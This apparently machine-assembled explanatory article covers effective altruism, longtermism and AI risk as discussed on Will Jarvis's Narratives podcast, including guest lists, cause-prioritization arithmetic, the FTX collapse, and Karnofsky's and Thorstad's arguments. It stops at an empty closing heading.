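# Effective altruism, longtermism and AI risk on Will Jarvis's Narratives podcast

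## What was Narratives, and how much of it concerned effective altruism?

Will Jarvis hosted Narratives, an interview podcast about progress, from July 2020 to July 2023. Its guests included economists, startup founders, historians and bloggers, and its subjects ranged from land taxes to the English Civil War. About one episode in ten dealt with effective altruism or questions that effective altruists were debating at the time, such as how much to worry about artificial intelligence.

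Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of helping others that do the most good. Ezra Klein, introducing it to a general audience in The New York Times' *Ezra Klein Interviews Holden Karnofsky* (2021), said that it was simple on one level and had influenced him a great deal over the previous five or six years. It becomes more complicated when effective altruists compare whole problems, such as malaria and pandemics, to decide where more money or work would do the most good, which they call cause prioritization. They commonly consider a problem's importance (how big it is), neglectedness (how few resources it gets) and tractability (how much additional resources would help). A huge problem can therefore rank below a smaller one if governments already spend billions on the first and almost nobody works on the second. The ranking also depends on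 the moral circle, the set of beings whose interests a person or society counts as mattering. Someone who includes farmed chickens in it will rank problems differently from someone who doesn't.

Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. Its defenders usually start from the point that far more people could live in the future than are alive now, so they take a special interest in existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of permanently destroying humanity's potential. Many of them rank AI among the greatest of these risks. Discussions of AI risk constantly refer to AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what their makers or users intend, and to transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.

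Narratives started out in progress studies, a separate movement from effective altruism that attracts some of the same people. Its members study why science, technology and living standards advance and how to speed up that progress. Both groups like big questions and numbers, but they can disagree about technology, since a person who fears human extinction may want some of it to arrive more slowly.

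### The show and its hosts

Narratives began with two hosts, Jarvis and his father David. In the first episode, released on 28 July 2020, they talked about their love of stories, a trip to Oxford and a professor in North Carolina who had studied under Tolkien and C. S. Lewis. The episode's web address is dated May 2019 (Narratives, 2019), but the second episode did not follow until 10 August 2020, so July 2020 is the safer starting date. Several early episodes had no billed guest and covered subjects such as Christmas trees, the domestication of animals and plants and, in October 2020, GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI had released that summer. By the end of the year, Narratives was mostly an interview show.

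Jarvis opened nearly every interview by saying that the podcast explored how the world is better than in the past, how it is worse, and the paths towards a better, "more definite vision of the future", a phrase still on the Narratives website. The word "definite" probably comes from the investor Peter Thiel, whose book *Zero to One* contrasts people who have a plan for the future with people who merely expect it to turn out well. The book appears in the show notes of at least one episode, and several guests had worked with Thiel or with people close to him.

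In June 2022, Jarvis gave a more personal reason for starting the podcast. Economists joke about a colleague who won't pick up a $20 bill from the pavement because, if it were real, somebody would already have taken it. In Narratives' *William Eden*, an interview with a biotech investor, Jarvis said he had started the show partly to talk to people who had found such bills, and to encourage others to look. (The machine-made transcript prints these words under Eden's name, though the speaker is plainly Jarvis. Similar errors throughout the show's transcripts make it harder to tell who held which view.) The remark explains a good deal about his choice of guests. An effective altruist sees a neglected cause as a bill on the pavement, and an energy entrepreneur sees an unbuilt geothermal plant the same way. Jarvis interviewed both kinds of people in much the same spirit.

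From August 2021, the spoken introduction no longer included the elder Jarvis. After that, Will Jarvis often brought in a friend to help with the questions, and the friends had different interests.

Craig Fratrik joined the interviews with Ben Kuhn and Holden Karnofsky, two of the guests closest to effective altruism. He had introduced Jarvis to Kuhn's blog, as Jarvis says at the start of Narratives' *Be Intentional with Ben Kuhn*. Quinn Lewandowski, who made seven appearances of his own on subjects such as hierarchy, rationality and the moral circle, sat in on the interview with the AI researcher Katja Grace. Lars Doucet had made video games for fifteen years before moving into housing economics and property tax policy, according to Roots of Progress' *Lars Doucet*. He first came on as a guest in September 2021 to discuss the nineteenth-century economist Henry George, who wanted governments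 to tax the value of land. He then returned repeatedly to co-host episodes on zoning, housing and land taxes.

That last interest became Jarvis's career. He had been a researcher in residence at On Deck, a company that runs programmes for startup founders. By June 2023, when he appeared in The Deep End's *Raising from Sam Altman to Build Land Valuation Models with Will Jarvis*, he was co-founder and chief executive of Valuebase, which builds models for valuing land and property. Hydrazine, an investment fund belonging to OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, had led Valuebase's $1.6 million funding round. In *Valuebase IRS Presentation*, Jarvis and Parkinson traced the company to a research grant for better valuation models and put its total venture funding at $8 million.

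Narratives ended soon after that. It had come out almost every Monday for nearly three years, but in May 2023 the gaps between episodes grew to about two weeks. The final episode, number 152, was an interview with Molly Mielke about agency, released on 10 July. Jarvis now hosts Assessment Matters, a podcast about property assessment for a narrower audience, which reached its 69th episode in February 2026.

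### The episodes on effective altruism and its neighbours

Fifteen episodes bear on the subject. The dates of the last four are approximate and follow from their place in the sequence.

| No. | Date | Guest | Role at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 3 May 2021 | Jacy Reese Anthis | Animal rights activist; founder of the Sentience Institute, which studies how the moral circle expands |
| 51 | 19 July 2021 | Alexey Guzey | Founder of New Science, a nonprofit for reforming research |
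| 58 | 6 September 2021 | Ben Kuhn | Chief technology officer of Wave, a mobile-money company in Africa |
| 59 | 13 September 2021 | Katja Grace | Head of AI Impacts, which researches the future of AI |
| 68 | 15 November 2021 | Nicholas Paul Brysiewicz | Director of strategy at the Long Now Foundation, which promotes long-term thinking |
| 74 | 27 December 2021 | Aaron Bergman | Recent Georgetown graduate and blogger |
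| 83 | 28 February 2022 | Buck Shlegeris | Chief technology officer of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit |
| 92 | 2 May 2022 | Holden Karnofsky | Co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker |
| 109 | 29 August 2022 | David Goldberg | Chief executive of Founders Pledge, which advises startup founders on giving |
| 112 | 19 September 2022 | Emad Mostaque | Founder and chief executive of Stability AI, maker of the image generator Stable Diffusion |
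| 113 | 26 September 2022 | Stuart Buck | Head of the Good Science Project, which works on science funding |
| 118 | Autumn 2022 | Jeffrey Ladish | Information-security specialist working on AI risk |
| 120 | Autumn 2022 | Rohit Krishnan | Essayist and investor |
| 137 | Early 2023 | Eli Dourado | Economist writing on technology and growth |
| 140 | Early 2023 | Jeremy Hadfield | — |

Fifteen of 152 episodes is just under 10 per cent, though people could reasonably draw the line elsewhere. The "EA" category on the Narratives website holds only five episodes, those with Anthis, Guzey, Kuhn, Bergman and Karnofsky, or about 3 per cent of the total. This is surely too strict, because it leaves out Grace and Shlegeris, although Jarvis listed effective altruism among the topics of the conversation in *AI Safety with Buck Shlegeris*. A looser count would reach twenty episodes, about 13 per cent,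 by adding the GPT-3 episode, two more on the moral circle, one on rationality and one on robotics and AI.

A tenth is a fair middle figure, but not all fifteen guests it includes were effective altruists. Guzey and Buck worked on reforming science. Mostaque ran an AI company, and Dourado belongs to progress studies. Their episodes are relevant because they touched on the same questions from outside the movement or from its edge.

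The fifteen episodes are also clustered in time. None are among the first 39 episodes or the last twelve, and between the Anthis episode in May 2021 and the Hadfield episode in early 2023 the rate is closer to one in seven. At least eleven came out before OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, so most of the show's discussion of AI dates from when the subject was still a minority interest.

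Other subjects took up as much of the podcast or more. Land, housing and cities account for at least fourteen episodes, about as many as effective altruism and related subjects combined. Narratives devoted much of the summer of 2022 to them, with guests on the housing crisis, zoning, public transport and what the writer Sam Bowman calls the housing theory of everything. The podcast also regularly covered venture capital, startups, science policy and the economics of innovation. Guzey and Buck fit better under the last two than under EA. The remaining episodes are hard to classify. They include one with an economist on pirates, others on the decline in interest rates over eight hundred years and on cryonics for pets, and several on the French theorist René Girard.

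### Guests in common with other podcasts

Most of the better-known EA guests also appeared elsewhere, often within months of their Narratives episodes. The clearest case is Grace, whose AXRP interview, *AI's Future and Impacts with Katja Grace*, came out on 23 July 2021, seven weeks before she was on Narratives. She later discussed the case for slowing AI down in Hear This Idea's *Katja Grace on Slowing Down AI*.

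Karnofsky's round of interviews lasted longer. In 2021 he appeared on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to people who want to do good, to discuss "The Most Important Century", his series of articles arguing that a dull, ordinary future is much less likely than it sounds. 80,000 Hours interviewed him again in *Holden Karnofsky on building aptitudes and kicking ass*, and Klein interviewed him that October. Jarvis and Fratrik followed in May 2022. Dwarkesh Patel, then also an independent interviewer, published Dwarkesh Podcast's *Holden Karnofsky* on 3 January 2023. By July Karnofsky had returned to 80,000 Hours for *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023).

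Narratives shared guests with other podcasts, and some of them appeared on Narratives first. Eden discussed longevity and the decay of empires on Clearer Thinking in 2021, a year before he discussed longevity and American decadence with Jarvis. Shlegeris was on Narratives in February 2022 and on Clearer Thinking that June. Bergman also co-hosted a student podcast that interviewed Robert Wiblin and Keiran Harris, who make the 80,000 Hours Podcast. Grace, Bergman and Shlegeris were also guests on Consistently Candid, a later show that tries to explain AI safety to non-experts.

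So Jarvis was seldom the first to hear these arguments, but his interviews differed in who asked the questions and who they were for. On AXRP, a podcast about research on existential risk from AI, the host Daniel Filan questioned Grace about her methods as one researcher to another, asking how someone else in the field should use her organisation's findings. She explained that AI Impacts takes questions too hard to answer directly and splits them into ever smaller ones, until it may be asking how good cotton gins were just before Eli Whitney's. With Jarvis and Lewandowski, she covered existential risks, AI safety and "the current state of the world" in a single conversation, and the following week's guest was Doucet on Henry George.

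Unlike Narratives, the 80,000 Hours Podcast aimed to get listeners to change careers, and it presented Karnofsky's articles partly as an effort to recruit people to his cause. It also disclosed a financial tie to him through Open Philanthropy, the largest financial supporter of 80,000 Hours. The interviews were still long and well prepared, and the hosts deserve credit for the disclosure. But their listeners already had some interest in these ideas, while a subscriber to Narratives might come across Karnofsky between an episode on social breakdown and one on biotech.

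Jarvis was an outsider to AI research, but he knew effective altruism's vocabulary and expected his listeners to know it too. When he asked Kuhn whether working directly on a problem was more rewarding than "earning to give", he didn't explain that the phrase means taking a well-paid job in order to donate much of the salary. He also called the whole subject "EA stuff" and moved on.

It is hard to know how many newcomers there were, because neither the show's Apple Podcasts page nor the other podcast directories that list it give audience figures. The Apple page has a few admiring reviews. One reviewer guessed that the show was for "people who want to understand things", which is too broad to help. When asked how important it is to think hard about the impact of one's career, Kuhn said that it matters enormously to anyone who cares about having an impact. He said that most people probably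 doubt this, "although maybe not most listeners to this podcast", but added that he didn't know who the listeners were.

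## How did guests decide which causes deserve money and careers?

Kuhn's advice to think hard about impact is useful only if people can tell a high-impact job from a low-impact one. Effective altruists usually start by comparing importance, neglectedness and tractability. 80,000 Hours teaches the same comparison in its career guide, using the terms "scale, neglectedness, and solvability". Multiplying these factors together is more useful than treating them as a checklist.

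### Multiplying the three factors

Each factor is a ratio:

- Importance is the good done per percentage point of the problem solved.
- Tractability is the number of percentage points solved per 1 per cent increase in resources.
- Neglectedness is the percentage increase in resources per extra dollar.

When a donor multiplies the three, "percentage points solved" and "percentage increase in resources" both cancel. What remains is the good done per extra dollar:

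(good done ÷ points solved) × (points solved ÷ % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources ÷ extra dollar) = good done ÷ extra dollar

Suppose a donor has $1 million and must choose between fighting a childhood disease and reducing the risk of an engineered pandemic. The numbers below are invented.

| | Childhood disease | Engineered pandemic |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy years of life gained by solving the whole problem | 10 million | 50 million |
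| Importance: healthy years per percentage point solved | 100,000 | 500,000 |
| Current yearly spending | $500 million | $50 million |
| Neglectedness: increase in spending from an extra $1 million | 0.2% | 2% |
| Tractability: points solved per 1% more spending | 0.2 | 0.005 |
| **Healthy years gained from the $1 million** | **4,000** | **5,000** |

The $1 million does more good if spent on the pandemic, but only slightly. The pandemic's tractability figure means that doubling the world's spending on it would remove 0.5 per cent of the problem, assuming that each dollar does as much good as the last. If the donor had guessed 0.3 per cent instead, the $1 million would gain 3,000 healthy years, fewer than if it were spent on the disease. It's hard to see how anyone could tell which guess is closer to the truth for a pandemic that has never happened, whereas doctors can at least run trials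 of a treatment for the disease.

So a close ranking may depend on the number the donor knows least about. This is a good reason to distrust close rankings, but not to give up on the comparison. If one cause came out a hundred times better than the other, halving the tractability guess would not change the choice. The ranking also applies only to the next dollar, since a cause becomes less neglected as more donors fund it.

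### Founders who promise the money early

David Goldberg runs Founders Pledge, which asks startup founders to commit at least 2 per cent of their personal proceeds to charity if they sell their company or take it public. Its donors therefore often have to think about causes before they have anything to give. According to the announcement for an early talk by Goldberg, 80,000 Hours: Cambridge's *How I Raised $178 Million for Effective Charity in Under Two Years*, legally binding pledges of equity totalled $178 million after eighteen months.

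In *David Goldberg*, Jarvis listed the subjects of his August 2022 conversation with Goldberg as philanthropy, how best to do good, and how founders should prioritize their giving, but he named no particular causes. If a founder signs a commitment to give at 28 and sells their company at 38, their original priorities may well be out of date by the time the money arrives, so it makes sense to commit early and wait to choose the cause.

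A pledge is also worth much less than its face value, because most startups never make their founders rich. Founders Pledge's website lists a January 2024 interview with "$10B Pledged to Charities" in its title. A more recent Founders Pledge post, *The $1.3 billion impact*, says that members have so far put more than $1.3 billion to use. Some of the difference is money that hasn't come due, but anyone judging the organisation should look mainly at the smaller number.

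After the United States made sweeping cuts to its foreign aid in 2025, Goldberg's group later started a fund with another charity to fill urgent gaps in global health, as The Life You Can Save's *Rapid Response Fund and a Smarter Approach to Philanthropy* describes. The three-factor comparison supports the decision. If a government withdrew half the $500 million in the invented disease example, an extra $1 million would raise spending by 0.4 per cent instead of 0.2 per cent. The donation would then add 8,000 healthy years, twice as many as before, and the disease would rank above the pandemic even if nothing else about either had changed.

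### Kuhn's two tests for a job

Kuhn never worked through a calculation like this on the show. He had tried earning to give at a startup that used machine learning to pick loans for its own hedge fund. The statistics interested him, but the models were already good and the company's main difficulty was finding investors. He tried selling the fund and did it badly, partly because he didn't care about running a hedge fund. He lost motivation and thinks even his modelling probably suffered.

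At Wave, Kuhn built a much simpler app and at one point did accounting for months. He said on Narratives that he became far more effective there because he cared about the result. When Jarvis asked what people miss when they choose a problem, Kuhn advised looking for work that "resonates", meaning work you don't have to force yourself to do. He added that some listeners should consider the opposite advice, because he might have been lucky and some of them might already be too unwilling to settle.

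Excitement alone would be a poor way to choose a cause, since plenty of people are excited about useless work. Fratrik took from Kuhn's story that people easily fool themselves about their impact, and Kuhn agreed. Kuhn had originally chosen earning to give because he thought most software companies' claims to improve the world, including Facebook's, were bogus. So in practice he was asking both whether the work does a lot of good and whether he could throw himself into it.

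Kuhn's evidence on the first test came mostly from M-Pesa, a mobile-money service in Kenya. M-Pesa reached towns at different times, so economists could compare incomes in towns that got an agent early with those in towns that got one late. He said they estimated that it had lifted 2 per cent of Kenyan households out of poverty. Nobody had managed to repeat its success elsewhere, so the opportunity looked neglected as well as large.

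The estimate is impressive, provided that agents didn't go first to towns that were about to get richer anyway. It is harder to apply to Senegal, Wave's biggest market. By Kuhn's account, Wave's largest competitor there was already earning about 1 per cent of the country's GDP from money transfers before Wave arrived with much lower prices. Wave's customers got a cheaper service and faster access to their cash, which isn't the same as getting mobile money for the first time. The savings alone, which Kuhn put at hundreds of millions of dollars a year, would still be a very good return for a startup. He was most excited that other kinds of company become possible once customers can pay electronically, a longer-term effect that is much harder to measure.

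Wave's founders had made a similar choice. They had a successful product for sending money from the United States to Kenya, but they shifted their attention to mobile money within African countries, which took at least another three years to catch on. Kuhn calls this willingness to ask whether you are working on the wrong thing "staring into the abyss". Jarvis mentioned that the mathematician Richard Hamming kept Friday afternoons free for much the same purpose.

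### Graduate school and first jobs

Kuhn thought that about 95 per cent of people overrate graduate school. He criticised its management, saying that supervisors have little reason to care whether their students make progress, and that students get career advice from professors, the people for whom academia worked out. He also said that graduate students are depressed at about the same rate as people whose spouse died a month ago. That comparison can't show that graduate school causes depression, because people at greater risk of it may be more likely to enrol.

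Kuhn had also tried an informal experiment with his former partner, who was writing a philosophy dissertation under a supervisor who needed two or three emails before he would answer. Kuhn knew no philosophy, but he met her for half an hour a week and asked whether she had sent the email. She told him afterwards that the meetings had saved her about a year. This is one student's guess, made to her own partner, though some supervision is plausibly better than none.

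Kuhn thought graduate school could still be right for some people. He had seen someone tweet that all their smart friends were now avoiding it, and he worried that his argument had persuaded too many people. He said academic research can have a big impact, and that the risks are smaller for people with an attentive supervisor, another career to fall back on, experience directing their own work and a clear reason for being there. Fratrik, then in the seventh year of an economics PhD at Duke, said he could have used the advice earlier.

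Aaron Bergman was at the start of his career when his episode appeared in December 2021, the month he graduated from Georgetown, where he had founded the university's effective altruism group. The group reposted the interview as Narratives (2022) and advertised "a key way he thinks people go wrong when choosing a career", without revealing what it was. The interview also covered how society treats children and whether drugs should need approval from the Food and Drug Administration. Bergman's later fundraising is better evidence of which causes he supports. In 2024 he helped raise nearly $29,000 for animals, mostly from effective altruists online, according to his own podcast, Pigeon Hour.

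### Two science reformers under an effective altruism label

The Narratives website has separate "EA" and "effective altruism" categories. Alexey Guzey's episode is in the first, and Goldberg's and Stuart Buck's are in the second. Guzey and Buck both want to change how governments and foundations fund science.

Guzey's place there probably comes from the last few minutes of Narratives' *New Science with Alexey Guzey* (2021), when Jarvis asked whether effective altruism was overrated or underrated. Guzey thought it was overrated within a narrow slice of the internet and underrated in the wider world, where most donors don't think enough about whether a charity works. He had once planned to become a development economist and work on poverty in Africa, but became more interested in the long term. He also said he doesn't like utilitarianism or consequentialism, the view that only an action's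 results make it right or wrong.

Guzey spent most of the hour discussing the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's main funder of medical research. He put its budget at about $40 billion a year, so the life sciences are not neglected in the ordinary sense. He argued that so much money produces discoveries even through a bad system, and that years of growth had hidden the system's faults. He had little hope of reforming the NIH from inside. Private funders such as the Howard Hughes Medical Institute offer more freedom, but he thought they mostly pick people who have already succeeded in universities.

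His solution was to build new institutions alongside the old ones. He was considering a year-long fellowship for people who love basic science but would otherwise leave to write software. He sounds most like an effective altruist here, because he asked what his money would change that wouldn't happen anyway. But he didn't compare science with malaria or pandemics, and he admitted that any estimate of the extra progress would be speculative.

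Jarvis asked Guzey about an earlier guest, Don Braben, who had run a research programme at BP by personally choosing scientists and giving them money with almost no conditions. Guzey found the idea appealing but said that everything depended on the taste of the person choosing. A donor who relies on taste no longer multiplies estimates of factors such as tractability, and may be right not to when nobody can estimate tractability in advance.

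The evidence connecting Buck with the movement is weaker. Jarvis's description of the September 2022 episode, *Stuart Buck* (2022), covers the rising age of NIH grantees, how to improve science and how well funders work, but doesn't mention effective altruism. Buck was previously a vice president at the foundation Arnold Ventures, and he compares his work to venture capital, according to *A Venture Capitalist for Better Science* in Issues in Science and Technology. Jarvis most likely used the label for anyone trying to give money away more intelligently.

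### Is earning to give a miserable way to live?

Guzey's main criticism was that effective altruists think about impact and forget about meaning. He said some become depressed because they neglect what makes life feel worthwhile, although he thought the movement was improving. (The transcript attributes part of this speech to Jarvis.) Jarvis said he had felt the same for a while but hadn't been able to put it into words. He doubted that making half a million dollars a year at a hedge fund and sending it to a malaria charity would make someone happy. Seven weeks later he asked Kuhn whether direct work was more rewarding, and Kuhn's answer supported his view.

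An effective altruist could reply to Guzey that how to do good and how much to give are separate questions. A person can give 5 per cent of their income to the best charity they can find and spend their time on music and family. This answers the objection to cause prioritization, but it doesn't help someone who has already taken a job they hate. Kuhn's point about motivation is a better reply to that person, since unhappy people may also do worse work.

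### Whose good counts?

The invented example counted only healthy years of human life. Jacy Reese Anthis, the guest on *Expanding The Moral Circle with Jacy Reese Anthis* (2021), would want to consider other beings too. The philosopher Jeff Sebo explained moral standing to the Prindle Institute (2025) by distinguishing responsibilities to someone from responsibilities that merely concern them. If a dog has moral standing, kicking it wrongs the dog and not just its owner. Sebo said that Western thinking has expanded the moral circle gradually and sometimes reluctantly, and that the expansion is unfinished even among humans.

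The usual argument for going further is that a being has a claim on us because it can suffer, and that its species matters no more than its nationality. Critics can reply that humans have richer lives, or that we owe more to members of our own community. Those may be reasons to give a chicken's suffering less weight, but they aren't obviously reasons to give it none.

Giving even a small weight to a hen's welfare can change a ranking. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a $1 million campaign would spare 2 million hens a year in cages. If a hen's year of relief counts for nothing, the campaign is worthless. If it counts for a thousandth of a healthy human year, the campaign is worth 2,000 healthy years, still fewer than the disease's original 4,000. At a hundredth, the campaign is worth 20,000 and easily beats both other causes. The campaign and the disease are equal at one five-hundredth,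 and no experiment on hens could show a donor whether the correct weight is above or below that.

Psychologists can at least study how people weigh human and animal lives. In Sentience Institute's *Matti Wilks on human-animal interaction and moral circle expansion* (2023), Wilks reported that adults will save one person over a hundred dogs or pigs, while children are much more likely to value human and animal lives similarly. Wilks suspected that people learn to favour their own species as they grow up, but stressed that the research was at a very early stage. Even if adults learned this preference, it could still be correct, since people also learn things that are true, such as arithmetic.

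Anthis has since extended the argument from farm animals to computers. Into AI Safety's *Thinking Through "Digital Minds" w/ Jacy Reese-Anthis* connects the two through moral circle expansion. If software could suffer, people might run enormous numbers of copies, and giving each copy even a tiny weight would again make them outweigh everything else in the calculation. A later Narratives guest, called Philosophy Bear, discussed the expanding moral circle alongside the prospect of bringing back everyone who has died.

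### Krishnan, and the collapse of FTX

Jarvis released his interview with Rohit Krishnan, *Rohit Krishnan* (2022), on 31 October 2022, before the crypto exchange FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November. FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was one of the effective altruism movement's largest donors. Krishnan's comments on the movement were therefore not a reaction to the scandal.

Jarvis lists effective altruism first among the episode's topics, but the list doesn't show what Krishnan thought of it. His outlook is clearer from his essays. An Infinite Loops research note on them picked out two themes that bear on the choice of causes: a few things account for most results, and people should follow their curiosity and accept failure. Someone who believes this could object that ranking causes favours problems people already understand. Guzey's example of early microscopes shows the difficulty.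 Until somebody stacked a few lenses and saw cells, nobody could ask how cells worked, let alone estimate how much progress a dollar would buy.

The best reply is that a donor still has to decide which curious people to fund. The donor can include exploration in the comparison as a small chance of a very large benefit, and might sensibly set aside part of the budget for it. If a few opportunities account for most of the good, comparing opportunities becomes more valuable. Kuhn used this reasoning to explain why Wave ignored all but the few projects that might matter most. The objection is stronger for a scientist choosing next week's experiment than for a foundation choosing between malaria and pandemics.

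Krishnan discussed FTX on another podcast, Infinite Loops. His second interview there, *Rohit Krishnan* (2022), came out on 8 December and covered what venture capitalists could learn from the exchange's failure.

All seven of these Narratives episodes came out before FTX collapsed. Guzey and Jarvis had worried that donors who earned to give would be unhappy, but the collapse damaged the case for the strategy in a way neither had raised. Bankman-Fried, the best-known person to have followed it, had taken his customers' money, and a jury convicted him of fraud in 2023. The three-factor comparison assumes the donor already has the money, so it doesn't help in judging how the donor got it. An effective altruist can consistently add a rule against fraud, but the rule has to come from outside the comparison.

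The philosopher William MacAskill, one of the movement's founders, later discussed the reasoning behind earning to give with Sam Harris in Making Sense's *Sam Bankman-Fried & Effective Altruism* (2024). That same month, in Clearer Thinking's *What should the Effective Altruism movement learn from the SBF / FTX scandal?* (2024), he considered whether Bankman-Fried had ever really believed in the movement's principles. When FTX collapsed, causes that had counted on its money became more neglected almost overnight, which raised their ranking by the movement's own criteria and gave the remaining donors more reason to support them.

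## Why put existential risk first?

Open Philanthropy was one of those remaining donors, and had been funding work on AI safety and pandemic prevention for years. Holden Karnofsky was helping to run it when he appeared on Narratives in May 2022. He had earlier left a hedge fund to co-found GiveWell, which looks for the charities that save or improve lives most cheaply, so he knew the case for malaria nets very well before he became preoccupied with AI.

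Jarvis and Craig Fratrik talked with Karnofsky about AI, philanthropy and the future. In his summary for Narratives, Jarvis highlighted that the "variance of future outcomes is much higher than people presume", meaning that possible futures differ more widely than people assume. People usually picture the year 2100 as something like today with better medicine and hotter summers, while Karnofsky's essays from the time consider outcomes ranging from human extinction to a civilisation spread across the galaxy.

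Existential risk comes first only if somebody can change the odds at a reasonable price, however widely the possible outcomes vary. If a coin toss will decide between paradise and extinction, a donor who can't affect the toss might as well buy malaria nets.

Karnofsky was comfortable funding things that would probably fail. In a fireside chat at South Park Commons, a community for people starting technology companies, he gave the contraceptive pill as an example of what private donors achieved when the government wasn't paying for the research. One success like that can make up for many failures. But a donor who bets on AI can also do harm. In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *History's most important century*, he and Dwarkesh Patel discussed whether he regretted Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI. Anyone who thinks OpenAI set off a dangerous race could reasonably say that the grant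 raised the risk Karnofsky wanted to reduce.

Open Philanthropy always spent part of its money on causes other than existential risk. Karnofsky divided the budget among several moral outlooks, an approach he calls worldview diversification, so global health and farm animals also got large sums. In his interview for The New York Times, Klein called each episode of his own show a little exercise in worldview diversification. He also admitted that he had a lot of trouble believing Karnofsky's wilder predictions.

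### The argument of the essays

Those predictions come from "The Most Important Century", which Karnofsky published on his blog, Cold Takes, in 2021. His argument in the essays goes roughly like this:

1. For most of history, growth fed on itself. More people had more ideas, better ideas produced more food, and more food supported more people. The loop weakened when richer families began to have fewer children.
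2. AI could restore the loop. If software could do everything that human scientists and engineers do, its owners could spend the proceeds of each discovery on more computers, and so on more researchers.
3. Research at that speed might soon produce technologies that now sound like science fiction. Karnofsky's main example is digital people, computer simulations of human minds that could work, make copies of themselves and live in any environment a programmer cared to build.
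4. A civilisation of digital people could spread through the galaxy and last for billions of years. Whoever set it up might be able to fix its values permanently.
5. AI capable of this research will probably arrive this century. In 2021 Karnofsky put the chance at about two in three by 2100, and at more than 10 per cent by 2036.

When 80,000 Hours discussed the series with him, the hosts listed mind uploading among the technologies that seem achievable. A reader can reject that and still accept much of the argument, because AI that automated research would be a huge event even without mind uploading.

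The second step is harder to do without. Research tends to get more difficult as a field matures. Karnofsky and the host, Spencer Greenberg, discussed this problem in Clearer Thinking's *The most important century* (2025), along with whether large numbers of AI systems could speed up research anyway. If each round of discoveries makes the next round twice as hard, doubling the number of AI researchers only keeps progress steady. Some experiments also can't be hurried, such as a trial that follows patients for ten years. I think these are reasons to expect a slower acceleration than Karnofsky describes, though it could still fit comfortably within a century.

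### 8,200 more years of growth

Karnofsky also offers a simple calculation to show that the present is already strange. At 2 per cent a year, an economy doubles about every 35 years. Over 8,200 years it doubles about 234 times:

1.02^8,200 ≈ 3 × 10^70

Our galaxy probably contains fewer than 10^70 atoms, and nobody could reach another galaxy in 8,200 years, even at the speed of light. Each atom would therefore have to support several economies the size of today's world economy.

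An economist might object that value can grow without using more atoms, since a good song uses no more matter than a bad one. Growth could continue that way for a while, but it's hard to imagine how anyone could make a single atom worth several world economies. Even at 1 per cent growth, the economy would reach the same size in about 16,000 years, a short time compared with the roughly 300,000 years our species has existed.

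So the kind of growth people now think of as normal can't last. It could speed up until it hits a limit, end in a collapse, or slow down. If the economy added the same amount each year, equal to 2 per cent of today's output, it would be only 165 times larger after 8,200 years. That future is physically possible but fairly dull.

The calculation also doesn't show when the change will come. A hundred years of 2 per cent growth would make the economy about seven times larger, and our galaxy could support an economy of that size. At best, Karnofsky has shown that we live in one of the eighty or so most unusual centuries. To argue that this century is the most important, he has to rely on his forecasts about AI.

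### People alive now and people who might live later

Karnofsky summarized the longtermist case at South Park Commons. If you want to help as many people as possible for the least money, he said, "guess where there's a lot of people: the future". A catastrophe that killed everyone would also prevent possibly trillions of future lives, so even a tiny reduction in its probability looks cost-effective.

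A second case for putting existential risk first doesn't depend on longtermism, because it counts only the people alive today, about 8 billion. Suppose a $400 million programme cut by one in 100,000 the chance of a catastrophe that would kill them all. On average it would save 80,000 lives at $5,000 each, which is roughly what GiveWell estimates for the best malaria charities. The programme's numbers are invented, and the one in 100,000 would be very hard to check.

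The two cases often support the same grants, but sometimes they support different ones. The philosopher Derek Parfit compared a war that kills 99 per cent of humanity with one that kills everybody. Someone who counts only people alive today would judge the second war about 1 per cent worse, but a longtermist would judge it vastly worse, because the survivors of the first could rebuild. A longtermist therefore has much more reason to pay for a remote shelter that would keep a few thousand people alive. Someone who counts only people alive today might also want AI sooner, because some of those people will die of cancer while they wait for a cure.

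Karnofsky has moved somewhat away from the longtermist framing. In July 2023 he talked to 80,000 Hours about where he differs from "hardcore utilitarianism", and Open Philanthropy renamed its longtermist programme after global catastrophic risks. That seems sensible to me, since a grant to prevent a pandemic can be justified without a theory about the far future.

### Thorstad's objection

The philosopher David Thorstad attacks the longtermist case on its own terms in *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023). Let each century that humanity survives have value *v*, and let every century carry the same risk *r* of extinction. Humanity survives this century with probability 1 − *r*, this century and the next with probability (1 − *r*)², and so on. The expected value of the future is:

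*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + *v*(1 − *r*)³ + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*

Suppose we cut this century's risk by a fraction *f* and leave every later century as dangerous as before. If humanity survives this century, it gets *v* for this century and *v*(1 − *r*)/*r* for what follows, for a total of *v*/*r*. The cut raises the chance of survival by *fr*, so the gain is *fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*.

If the risk is 20 per cent per century and we cut this century's risk by one-tenth, then *r* = 0.2 and *f* = 0.1. Before the cut, the future is worth 4*v*. Afterwards, this century's risk is 18 per cent and the future is worth 0.82 × 5*v*, or 4.1*v*. The cut adds only a tenth of one century's value. Even removing this century's risk completely would add only *v*. The trillions of future people hardly affect the answer, because humanity will probably die out before most of them can exist.

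This is awkward for people who argue that existential risk deserves priority because it is so high, since each percentage point of reduction is worth less when the risk is higher. Lowering the risk by one percentage point adds 0.05*v* if the risk is 20 per cent in every century, but 0.5*v* if it is 2 per cent.

Thorstad's result does not weaken the case based on people alive now. Cutting the chance of extinction from 20 to 18 per cent would save 160 million lives on average, which would be a wonderful use of a foundation's money. But his result removes the astronomical multiplier that came from counting future people, so a donor who relied on it to justify very small or doubtful reductions in risk has a much weaker argument.

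One reply is that later centuries may be worth more than this one. If the second century is worth 2*v*, the third 3*v* and so on, the same cut adds 0.5*v*. If the values rise as squares instead (4*v*, 9*v* and so on), it adds 4.5*v*. Those gains are larger but hardly astronomical. To outweigh a 20 per cent risk, value would have to grow by more than 25 per cent per century indefinitely. The economy now grows much faster than that, but a person with seven times the income isn't seven times better off, and Karnofsky's own calculation shows that such growth must eventually stop. Anyone who believes there will be digital people has a better reason to expect later centuries to be worth far more, because their population could be enormous.

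### Will the danger pass?

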